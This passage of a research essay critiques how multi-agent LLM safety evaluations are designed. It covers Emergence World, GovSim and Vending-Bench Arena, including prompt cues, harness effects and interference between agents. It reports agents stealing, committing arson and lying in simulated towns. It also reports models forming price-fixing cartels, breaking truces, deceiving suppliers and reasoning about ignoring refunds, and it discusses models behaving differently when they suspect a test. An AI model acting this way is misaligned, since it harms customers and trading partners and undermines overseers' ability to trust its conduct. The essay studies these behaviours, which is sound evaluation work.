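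Neutral roles are easier to design in a simple world. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to extract the resource. Emergence World can't easily copy this, because its ten different roles are part of what makes it a town. Its designers could instead keep the professions and remove the instructions to confront, take and destabilise. To test the effect of relationships, researchers can vary them and hold the model fixed. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this in GovSim by assigning relations between agents in teams that each run on one model, so differences in ability between models can't determine who leads and who exploits whom.

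To measure how much a ban restrains a model, researchers also need a version without the ban. Suppose one model's agents steal 50 times with no ban and five times with an explicit one, while another model's agents never steal in either version. The second model has the better record, but only the first model's behaviour changed in response to the ban. The agents in the Claude world committed no crimes under the existing bans, but without a version that omits them, researchers can't tell whether the bans made a difference.

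Enforcement changes what the count measures, because a penalty gives even an agent with no respect for the rule a reason to hold back. An agent that cared about nothing but credits would steal when

*g* > *q* × *f*

where *g* is the number of credits it expects to gain, *q* is the chance of being caught and *f* is the fine. In Emergence World the victim always learns who the thief was, so *q* is effectively 1, but there is no fixed fine. The description of the punching tool says only that assault "may result in consequences". Whether anything happens depends on the other agents, so theft may be cheap in one world and costly in another even though the written rules are the same. If the software blocked theft altogether, only the attempts would be worth counting.

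Many of these tests can be done without another 15-day run. Akkil and colleagues explain how to rebuild any agent's full system prompt at any turn from the published text and the state of the world at that moment. A researcher with the logs could rebuild Blackbox's prompt from just before the first punch in the Grok world, then sample 100 replies from each model with and without the line about social dominance. This would measure only the line's immediate effect, so studying a feud that develops over several days would still require a full run.

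### Why no prompt is neutral for every model

GPT-4o looks like the most aggressive of the eight models under the survival study's default prompt and much less so under the version with the game sentence, and nothing in the data shows which result reflects how it "really" behaves. The default prompt gives the agents no goal, but it does mention that they can "attack and kill other agents" to get energy, without stating whether they should. The version with the game sentence is just as plausible as a baseline.

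Leaving things out doesn't solve the problem either. If a prompt says nothing about violence, the model has to infer whether it is in a video game, where hitting people is normal, or in something more like a workplace. Models with different training may infer different things. Even a factual detail can act as a cue, such as the line in Emergence World's prompt that names the agent's model. So can anything that suggests the model is being tested.

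In the equation above, a neutral prompt would be one for which *c* is zero for every model. The term *c* measures how far a model's behaviour under one prompt departs from what we would expect from its average over a set of prompts. If researchers choose a different set, the averages change, and a prompt that looked neutral may no longer do so.

Someone choosing a model for a particular deployment can test it with that deployment's own prompt, even if the prompt is slanted. Researchers studying general tendencies should use a varied set of prompts and publish the result for each, because an average would hide a reversal like the one between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Consistent behaviour across the set is better evidence of a stable tendency. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, never attacked under either prompt in the survival study, but that was only 12 trials, six per prompt. A model that attacked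 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never attacking in 12 trials.

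## Does an identical setup treat every model alike?

A comparison could be unfair even if the prompt affected every model in the same way. Each model also runs with its own settings, such as whether it reasons before replying, and the harness may suit some models better than others. Emergence World used the same town and harness for every model but left several settings at the vendors' defaults.

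### What Emergence World left to the vendors

The table shows which of these conditions Akkil and colleagues disclose in their paper. An API is the connection through which a harness sends requests to a vendor's model.

| Condition | What the paper discloses | What could still differ between models |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Full identifiers for the single-model worlds, shorter names for the mixed world | Which variant of Grok ran in the mixed world |
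| Reasoning | "Non-reasoning" in Grok's identifier, nothing for the others | Whether the model thinks before it acts |
| Temperature | Vendor default | How randomly the model chooses words |
| Context window | Vendor default | How much text the model can take in at once |
| Tool calls | One at a time, with any final text discarded | How often the model gets the format wrong |
| API errors | Three retries, with growing waits | How many turns agents lose to failed requests |
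| Refusals | Nothing | How often the model declines to take part |
| Speed | Nothing | How many turns agents get per day |

Reasoning here means the private text that many models produce before they reply. Grok ran as grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning, and Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* says this variant skips reasoning to respond faster. Gemini 3 models reason by default, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. Unless the company changed that default, Gemini's agents could think privately about a theft before committing it, while Grok's could not. The Gemini world had the most crimes, but it isn't clear whether reasoning would raise or lower the count. It might remind an agent that theft is illegal, or help it plan a better theft.

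Grok's version in the mixed world is less certain. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast* describes the reasoning and non-reasoning modes as two separate models, so the identifier determines which one runs. The paper's list for the mixed world gives only "grok-4-1-fast", which is probably an abbreviation, because the same list shortens gemini-3-flash-preview to "gemini-3-flash". If Grok's agents did reason in the mixed world, that could explain part of the fall in their violation rate, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to their neighbours. A new run might not settle the question, because the old identifier would now lead to a different model. The model catalogue LLM Reference reports that xAI retired both variants on 15 May 2026 and redirects requests for them to Grok 4.3.

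Giving every model the same temperature would not necessarily be fairer than using the defaults. Google recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values can make it loop or perform worse. Differences in context window size probably mattered less. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Non-Reasoning)* lists a window of two million tokens (word fragments), twice Gemini's, but the harness summarises old memories and conversations, so the prompts may never have approached either limit.

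An agent can lose its turn because of a refusal or an error. If a model writes "I would rather not take part" as ordinary text, the harness discards it and the agent does nothing while its energy falls. A vendor's outage has the same effect if all three retries fail. Without the number of empty turns for each model, readers can't tell a peaceful agent from one that often failed to act.

Speed may matter for a similar reason. Suppose ten agents take turns one after another without a pause. If a turn takes ten seconds, each agent gets 864 turns a day, but if it takes a minute, each gets 144. Slower agents have fewer chances to steal, and also fewer to earn credits and recharge. Akkil and colleagues don't explain how their harness schedules turns, so speed may or may not have had this effect in their town.

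### Were the models matched by cost?

List prices don't support Akkil and colleagues' claim that the four models were similar in cost. For a million input tokens and a million output tokens respectively, xAI charged $0.20 and $0.50, and Google charged $0.50 and $3 for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI launched GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2, and Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15.

A request with 10,000 tokens of prompt and 200 tokens of reply would cost about 0.2 cents on Grok, 0.3 on GPT-5-mini, 0.6 on Gemini and 3.3 on Claude, ignoring reasoning charges and discounts for repeated text. Claude would cost nearly six times as much as Gemini and about sixteen times as much as Grok. Price is at best a rough guide to capability, but a gap this large makes it more plausible that the Claude world's record was partly due to a stronger model.

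### The line that names the model

Every agent's prompt contained the words "Your brain is powered by", followed by the name of its model. Language models learn from text about language models, including news stories, jokes and vendors' descriptions. An agent told that it runs on Claude might imitate the behaviour it has read about, and an agent told that it runs on Grok might be more provocative because Grok has that reputation. Some of the difference between the worlds would then come from the model name in the prompt.

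Akkil and colleagues did not test whether telling agents which model they run on changes their behaviour. It may have no effect, since training may already have taught each model what it is. Researchers could test every label on every model, using prompts rebuilt from the logs. Four models and six labels (the four real names, an invented name and no name) would make 24 combinations. If agents on all four models steal less when told they run on Claude, the label matters. If Grok's agents steal equally often under every label, the label doesn't explain their thefts.

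The invented name helps separate the effect of Claude's reputation from any confusion a wrong name might cause, since it would be as wrong for Grok as "Claude" but has no reputation. For most later comparisons, deleting the line that names the model would be simplest, unless the real deployment also tells agents which model they run on.

### Low crime or low activity?

The low crime count in the GPT-5-mini world may reflect inactivity. Akkil and colleagues explain in their announcement that the agents in that world died because they "failed to take actions related to survival".

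To separate inactivity from restraint, we can write the expected number of thefts as

thefts = turns × P(opportunity) × P(choice | opportunity) × P(success | choice)

An agent has an opportunity to steal on any turn when someone with credits is within reach. Only P(choice | opportunity), the chance that the agent then chooses to steal, measures its propensity. Suppose model A's agents get 1,000 turns, have an opportunity in 20% of them, choose to steal in 5% of those opportunities and succeed 90% of the time. They commit nine thefts. Model B's agents get 100 turns, have an opportunity in 10% of them, choose to steal in 20% of those opportunities and succeed half the time. They commit only one theft, although they are four times as likely to choose to steal when they have the opportunity.

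GPT-5-mini's agents did very little. Only 23.5% of the buildings in their world were visited by three or more agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude world, and together they published 12 posts, compared with 249 by Claude's agents. Their early deaths don't fully explain this. Grok's agents died even sooner, yet 64.7% of the buildings in their world were visited by three or more agents, and 56.4% of the standard tools were used by three or more, compared with 21.4% in the GPT-5-mini world.

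On the other hand, a starving agent with a theft tool has a strong reason to steal, so two crimes among ten dying agents could also reflect restraint. The logs could help decide between these explanations. An agent that died with enough credits for a recharge failed to use them. Restraint is more plausible if an agent had used similar tools successfully but died with no credits next to a neighbour who had some.

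Weak capability can also increase violations. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four models serve customers in a simulated bank with rules based on EU law. The most common failure was processing a customer's withdrawal from a credit agreement when the rules didn't allow it, often because the agent had miscounted the 14-day limit. A model that can't count days reliably will break this rule even if it isn't inclined to.

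Over a long run, an agent may also lose track of what is happening. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, gave agents tasks in which the true state of the world was known at every step. The agents' beliefs about the world became inaccurate before their actions became invalid. Stronger models coped with harder tasks, but they also failed suddenly once the difficulty passed a certain point. In a simulated town, such an agent might take revenge for a theft that never happened.

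A competence check before the main run would catch some of these problems. Researchers could remove the crime tools and test whether each model's agents can earn credits, recharge and stay alive for two days. They could set a pass mark in advance, and if a model falls short, fix the harness or leave the model out. Huyut required a minimum share of readable replies before the main experiment could start. In the pilot, 96.8% of conversations in one harness and all conversations in the other four ended with a readable message.

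For models that pass, researchers should report violations per opportunity, and report harm alongside task success. Huyut counted forbidden actions and unnecessary refusals separately, so an agent that refused every request would have no forbidden actions but would fail every case that required it to act. Similarly, a report on GPT-5-mini would state that it committed two crimes and that there were no survivors, which is harder to mistake for good behaviour than the crime count alone.

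### How much can the harness matter?

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, playing the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. These were Astra's best scores on each harness, at different reasoning settings. When both harnesses used the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%.

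Such numbers are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already complained about the generic harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's complaint.

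Emergence World's harness may have a similar problem. It puts recent conversations back into the prompt, but Akkil and colleagues don't say whether it also keeps the models' private reasoning. Google provides encrypted "thought signatures" so that Gemini can carry its reasoning from one request to the next. If the harness dropped them, Gemini's agents would have had to work without their earlier reasoning, while the non-reasoning Grok model would have been unaffected.

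Changing the harness can greatly change models' scores without changing their ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in different harnesses. On a set of programming tasks, switching from a specialised harness to a general one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both scores fell by 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

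In other comparisons, changing the setup changes which model scores higher. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested current models on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In another harness, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but the 24-task shift in the gap between the models is much harder to explain by chance.

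Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to small design choices. The PI harness sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block an agent until the agent's time runs out. GPT usually avoided this by setting its own limits. The OpenHands harness stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 runs where Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi did best in a third harness, openJiuwen. In a simulated town, similar mistakes in a recharge command could kill an agent.

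Changing the harness affects some models much more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one percentage point.

These results concern how well models do their work. There is less evidence on whether they obey rules, but some comes from Huyut's bank, where each of four models handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses. When another copy of the model reviewed its actions, Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly, the best of the four. When it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst of the four. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five harnesses. But the test of whether the harness affected the models differently gave a p-value of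 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the changes in rank are suggestive at best.

The strongest evidence against large harness effects comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which reports more than 60,000 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. The harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Two of the three harnesses changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. That harness split questions into parts for separate copies of the model, often leaving out the multiple-choice options.

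But that average combines large changes in opposite directions. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When Gringras used the harness that split up questions, Claude Opus 4.6's safety score on this benchmark fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and models of similar ability. Gringras used questions with short answers, so the two positions are compatible. A 15-day simulation is closer to the long tasks Zhang and colleagues describe, although most of their evidence is about success at programming. Nobody seems to have measured how much changing only the harness would alter the number of crimes in a town like Emergence World.

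### The same harness or the best one for each?

Researchers can reasonably make the comparison fair either by running every model in the same harness or by running each model in the harness that suits it best. ARC Prize now publishes results for both a shared harness and one that uses the vendor's own features, because each helps answer a different question.

Testing models in a shared harness helps a company that already has an agent system choose a model for it. It also rules out differences in software as a cause of differences between models. But the result may apply only to that harness. If the harness discards reasoning, for example, it puts a model that relies on its earlier reasoning at a disadvantage.

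Testing each model in its best harness suits a company choosing between complete systems. It is also closer to how vendors deploy their models, which is OpenAI's main argument for it. But a good result may reflect the engineers' work more than the model, and one vendor may have spent far longer on tuning than another.

Researchers also can't assume that a vendor's own product is the best harness for its model. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it on the third. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that no harness was best for all ten models it tested.

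When researchers compare violations using the best harness for each model, they also have to decide what "best" means. The harness with the fewest crimes may be one that blocks theft or leaves the agents too confused to act. It would be better to choose each model's harness by how well its agents survive and use ordinary tools, and to count violations only afterwards. If one model's agents still steal more than another's in both the shared harness and the ones chosen this way, the harness becomes a less likely explanation.

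Emergence World used a shared harness with vendor default settings, so its results come closest to showing what might happen if an operator ran these four models in Emergence AI's software without adjusting the settings for any of them.

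## What do worlds with several models show?

A mixed world puts several models in one town, so their agents all live through the same fires, votes and news. In separate towns, one model's agents may have a harder time than another's, which makes the models harder to compare. A mixed world is also closer to a real deployment, in which an operator's agents will meet agents running on other vendors' models. The disadvantage is that the agents change one another's circumstances. If one model's agents burn down houses, the other models' agents become homeless, and their behaviour afterwards depends partly on what the first model's agents did.

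### Why ten agents are not ten separate tests

A drug trial normally relies on the assumption that one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's health. When this assumption fails, statisticians call it interference. Vaccine trials are a common example, because vaccinated people also protect their unvaccinated neighbours.

Without interference, an agent's number of violations would depend only on its own model and circumstances. With interference, it depends on the models of all ten agents:

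*y*ᵢ(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*₁₀)

Four models can be assigned to ten agents in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million. Emergence World's mixed world uses one of these assignments, and its agents might have behaved differently under another.

Interference also makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell whether a person's movements cause the reflection's or the other way round. Similarly, if two neighbours become violent, either may have provoked the other, or both may be reacting to the same shortage.

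Suppose agents A and B each have an inclination to offend, *a* and *b*, and each also responds to the other's offences with strength *s*:

*y*(A) = *a* + *s* × *y*(B)

*y*(B) = *b* + *s* × *y*(A)

If *a* is 6, *b* is 0 and *s* is 0.5, A commits eight violations and B commits four. The totals are the same if *a* is 8, *b* is 4 and *s* is 0. A researcher who knows only the totals can't tell whether B is inclined to commit violations or only retaliates.

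### Who broke the rules in the mixed world

The table combines the role assignments and the violation breakdown that Akkil and colleagues published for the mixed world. It uses their total of 237 violations, not the 352 in their announcement.

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
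| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

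Without Flora and Mira's 216 violations, Gemini's violation rate would be close to those of GPT-5-mini and Grok. Anchor, the remaining Gemini agent, broke rules in 0.6% of its actions, compared with about 0.5% for the GPT-5-mini agents and 0.4% for the Grok agents. The Claude agents' rate was much lower, at 0.04%.

The two worst offenders, Flora and Mira, both ran on Gemini. If the models had been assigned to characters at random and made no difference to behaviour, this would happen one time in 15. That is some evidence against Gemini, and the 683 crimes in the Gemini-only world add to it. But Flora and Mira may have encouraged each other, which would make them closer to one observation than two.

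### Normative drift

Akkil and colleagues compared each model's violation rate in the mixed world with its rate in its own world. The Grok agents' rate fell from 4.6% of actions to 0.4%, while the Claude agents' rose from zero to 0.04%. They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms its neighbours practise. They think well-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents and badly behaved ones corrupted a Claude agent.

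Their descriptions of the neighbours don't agree. They credit the Grok agents' improvement to a "low-violation majority", but say that the Claude agents, who lived in the same town, were among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate by number of agents, because eight of the ten committed nine violations or fewer.

The Claude agents' rise comes entirely from Kade's threat and two thefts against Flora, all on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. This fits retaliation much better than drift. If Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms, we would expect it to rob other agents too, or to start before anyone had harmed it. Flora's arson campaign was under way by the fourth day, so Kade lived alongside it for six days without a violation.

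Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations in over 4,000 actions in the same town. It wrote research that built on four earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade, and helped build a brick monument to the agents that had died. Lovely doesn't seem to have picked up its neighbours' norms, whatever they were.

Kade's disposition could also have been the same in both worlds. It might have retaliated in the Claude world if someone there had burned down its home, but nobody did. The numbers alone aren't enough to establish a change either, because Kade was more than twice as active in the mixed world, so a single episode at a random point in its activity would have had a 69% chance of falling there. Kade's threat to Flora is better evidence of a cause, because Kade listed the fires when making it.

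Lying moved in the opposite direction to crime. The ten agents in the Claude world told 18 confirmed lies, while the two Claude agents in the mixed world told none. This difference is more likely to be chance than a sign that worse neighbours made the agents more honest. The 18 lies came from about four episodes, so two agents behaving the same way would produce 0.8 episodes on average, and none about 45% of the time.

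The fall in the Grok agents' violations is harder to dismiss, because they seem to have committed fewer in the mixed world from the beginning. Over the first five logged dates, the judge flagged 399 actions in the Grok world, of which three of the ten agents would account for about 120 on average. Over the same dates, it flagged only 70 actions in the mixed world, by all ten agents together. The Grok world lasted only about four days, so without matching the dates, the fall could have come from comparing different periods.

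This still doesn't show that they learned restraint. In the Grok world, the first punch led straight to a second, and all nine of an agent's neighbours ran on Grok. In the mixed world, only two did. If Grok agents fight only one another, and each pair fights equally often in both worlds, their crime rate in the mixed world should be two ninths of the rate in the Grok world. Crimes made up an estimated 2.0% of actions in the Grok world, so the predicted rate in the mixed world is 0.45%. The actual rate was 0.44%. The match is partly luck, because the 2.0% is estimated from rounded figures, but it shows that the rate could fall without any change in the agents' norms. This explanation would be wrong if the log showed that Blackbox's victims mostly ran on other models.

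The two-agent example produces the same pattern. If both agents run on A's model, each commits 12 violations, and if both run on B's model, neither commits any. When A and B share a world, A commits eight and B commits four. A seems to have improved and B to have got worse, although their inclinations and readiness to respond have not changed.

The agents' roles are another possible explanation. Akkil and colleagues compare the three Grok agents from the mixed world (Blackbox, Anvil and Genome) with all ten agents in the Grok world. The ten include Flora and Anchor, which were fighting on the first day in the Grok world but ran on Gemini in the mixed world. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both worlds.

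GPT-5-mini may show the clearest sign of worse behaviour in the mixed world, though Akkil and colleagues barely mention it. They report almost no change, from 0.4% to 0.5%. But its ten agents committed two crimes in their own world, while its two agents in the mixed world committed five violations, a rise from 0.2 to 2.5 per agent. One agent, Horizon, committed four of the five, so the rise could come from a single feud. The agents may also have lived for different lengths of time in the two worlds. The log would show whether Horizon's victims had attacked it first.

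If Akkil and colleagues meant only that neighbours affect behaviour, they are right, and that is a good reason not to rely on tests of a model in isolation. But an operator needs to know whether bad neighbours provoke an agent or change it, since an agent that only retaliates should be safe again once the provocation stops. To find out, researchers could copy Kade, with its memories from the tenth day, into a peaceful town where Flora had never lived. If Kade stole from neighbours who had done nothing to it, drift would be a better explanation than retaliation.

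### Does the rate follow the model or the role?

Kade's neighbours changed along with its model, which also weakens Akkil and colleagues' claim that violation rates depend on the model and not the role. The table shows the three conditions they have data for and the fourth they would need to test that claim.

| Kade's model | Every neighbour on the same model | Mixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 0.07% |
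| Grok | 3.6% | Not run |

Isolating the model's effect would require running Kade on Grok in the mixed town and leaving the other nine agents unchanged. If Kade then behaved like the average Grok agent there, its rate would be about 0.4%, and the gap between the models would shrink from 3.5 percentage points to less than 0.4.

The mixed world has ten characters, played by three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. The models could be assigned to the characters in 25,200 ways, and the published run used one of them.

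### Rotating models through roles

Researchers can separate a model's effect from its role's effect by rotating models through the roles, as Roytburg and Ippolito did with personas in their social networks. With four models and four roles, a Latin square needs only four runs. Each model plays each role once, and every run contains each model once. The other six characters keep the same models throughout.

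| Run | Flora | Anchor | Mira | Kade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude | Grok | Gemini | GPT |
| 2 | Grok | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
| 3 | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Grok |
| 4 | GPT | Claude | Grok | Gemini |

Suppose the role of Flora adds six violations, Anchor four, Mira two and Kade none, while Gemini adds ten, Grok five, GPT two and Claude none. In the first run, Claude plays Flora and commits six violations, while GPT plays Kade and commits two. Claude looks worse, although GPT would commit two more violations than Claude in the same role. Over all four runs, each model plays every role once, so the roles raise every model's average equally. Claude averages three violations and GPT five, and this difference of two is the true difference between the models.

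This calculation assumes that a role adds the same number of violations for every model and that the agents don't affect one another. Neither assumption is safe in a simulated town. In this square, for instance, Grok plays Anchor only when Claude plays Flora. If Claude's Flora is unusually peaceful, Grok's Anchor will have less to fight about. Running all 24 arrangements of the four models would pair them more evenly and show how much the agents affect one another's behaviour.

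For the whole town, researchers could keep the original mix of models and shift each model to the next character in each run. After ten runs, each character would have run on Gemini three times, Grok three times, and Claude and GPT-5-mini twice each. Ten runs of 15 days would be expensive, but they can run at the same time, and shorter runs may be enough to study crimes that start in the first week.

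### Changing the mix and fixing the neighbours

Rotation does not show how a model's behaviour depends on how common it is. Researchers could test this by running towns with one, three, five, seven and ten Grok agents and plotting the violations per Grok agent. A flat line would suggest that each agent's rate does not depend on how many of the others are Grok. If Grok agents mostly fight one another, the line should rise with their number. A sudden jump would be a warning to operators that a safe population can become dangerous when it grows slightly.

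*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to study cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In this kind of analysis, strategies that score well become more common. A strategy that exploits cooperators can do well while it is rare, then badly once it mostly meets copies of itself, so a result from one mix of strategies may not hold in another.

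Including agents whose behaviour is known also helps. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares populations of only language-model agents with populations in which a fifth of the agents choose at random. A random agent can't retaliate or learn from its neighbours, so its choices don't depend on which model is under test. Model families still produced markedly different levels and patterns of cooperation. Even variants of related models with altered alignment training sometimes produced different group behaviour, so a result for one version may not apply to the next.

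Melting Pot, the 2021 test suite for agents without language, takes this idea furthest. Leibo and colleagues divide each population into the focal agents being tested and background agents that they trained in advance and froze. The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the visitors in others. Two candidate agents can therefore face the same partners in the same positions.

In Emergence World, each model under test could take a turn controlling Kade and Lovely, while the other eight characters run on fixed model versions. This could be done in two towns, one where the other eight are peaceful and one where they include an arsonist. Comparing a model's results across the two towns would show how it responds to bad neighbours. Models could also be compared more fairly by looking at their results in the same town.

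Even when the neighbours' models are held fixed, their behaviour can change with the candidate. One candidate might persuade Flora to stop burning buildings on the second day, while another might provoke more fires. An operator would want to count these changes because they are an effect of deploying the model. A researcher measuring retaliation needs tighter control, such as a scripted agent that burns down the candidate's home on the tenth day of every run.

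### Price-fixing among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena provides the most recent evidence on models that compete directly. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built it from a test in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in early 2026, as Futurism reported, and price-fixing has appeared in several rounds since.

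The July round had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms. The pseudonyms prevent an agent from treating a rival differently because of its vendor's reputation.

Sol proposed the first cartel, in which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. This would leave a good margin over the wholesale price of $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the cut the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it punish Opus, but management never intervened in any run.

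Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports totals of 11 broken truces for Opus, two for Sol and one for Kimi. At one point Opus identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but it later proposed price floors.

Those totals partly reflect what the rivals did. An agent has to make a truce before it can break one, so a model that deals more with its competitors has more opportunities to cheat them. Even if Opus's matching price cut counts as a broken truce, Sol had already broken the agreement. A better table would show how many truces each model made, how many it broke first and how many it broke in response to a rival.

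The refund figures are easier to attribute to the model, because paying a refund doesn't require a rival's cooperation. Over the six runs, Opus paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655. Opus may have had fewer dissatisfied customers, but a 77-fold gap is difficult to explain that way. In one run, Opus also reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

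The leading model also changed under competition. On the solo leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. In the competitive Arena, Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic mistakenly presents the $11,182 as a competitive result. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the reversal could be chance.

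The results in September were quite different. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games without collusion, but all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments.

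| Model | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in the Arena (four games) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less with rivals nearby, but Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share and moved narrowly ahead of Grok. A model's solo score therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do in a particular market. Four games are too few to say whether Opus copes better with competition.

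The September results don't establish that these models are less inclined to fix prices than the July ones, because a cartel needs at least two willing members and all three competitors had changed. Opus 5.5 might join one if a rival proposed it, as Sol did in July. Lying to a supplier needs no partner among the competitors, so the September deceptions are better evidence about each model, at least in this market.

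In the June round, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to initiate price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted with the other agents much more often. An operator would have to worry about the cartels either way, but counting them per conversation with a rival would show whether Fable 5 was also more willing to collude when it had the chance.

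The setup may also affect behaviour. In a simulated auction described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on minimum prices, and agents took turns making the profitable trades. Nothing in their prompts suggested either practice. If agents on every model collude when they can talk privately, removing the channel may do more to prevent cartels than choosing a different model.

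Andon Labs could learn more from the Arena by keeping some competitors the same between rounds. The June, July and September rounds had no model in common. While vendors still offer the versions of Sol and Kimi that played in July, Opus 5.5 could take Opus 5's place against them. If it still formed no cartels after several games in which Sol proposed them, that would be much better evidence of a change between the two versions of Opus.

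## Does it matter if a model recognises the simulation?

The customers in the Vending-Bench Arena are simulated, so no real person paid more when agents fixed the price of drinks there. A model that takes this into account may behave differently in a real shop. Researchers call a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". It may show in the model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions or its internal activity, and it need not involve a conscious belief.

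Evaluation awareness distorts a comparison mainly when it affects some models more than others. Some models suspect a test far more often than others, and suspicion can make behaviour better or worse. One model may behave well because it thinks it might be graded, while another may burn down the town hall because it thinks no real people work there.

### A simulation, a test and a role

A trainee pilot in a flight simulator knows that the cockpit isn't real, and if an examiner is sitting behind her, she also knows that someone is assessing her. An actor playing a pilot knows that his cockpit is fake too, but nobody is testing his flying, and he will crash the plane if the script requires it.

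An agent in Emergence World that treats the town as invented has recognised a simulation, but it has recognised a safety test only if it also infers that researchers are watching for misconduct. An agent that starts a fire because its role seems to call for one may not have considered whether the town is invented or whether researchers are watching.

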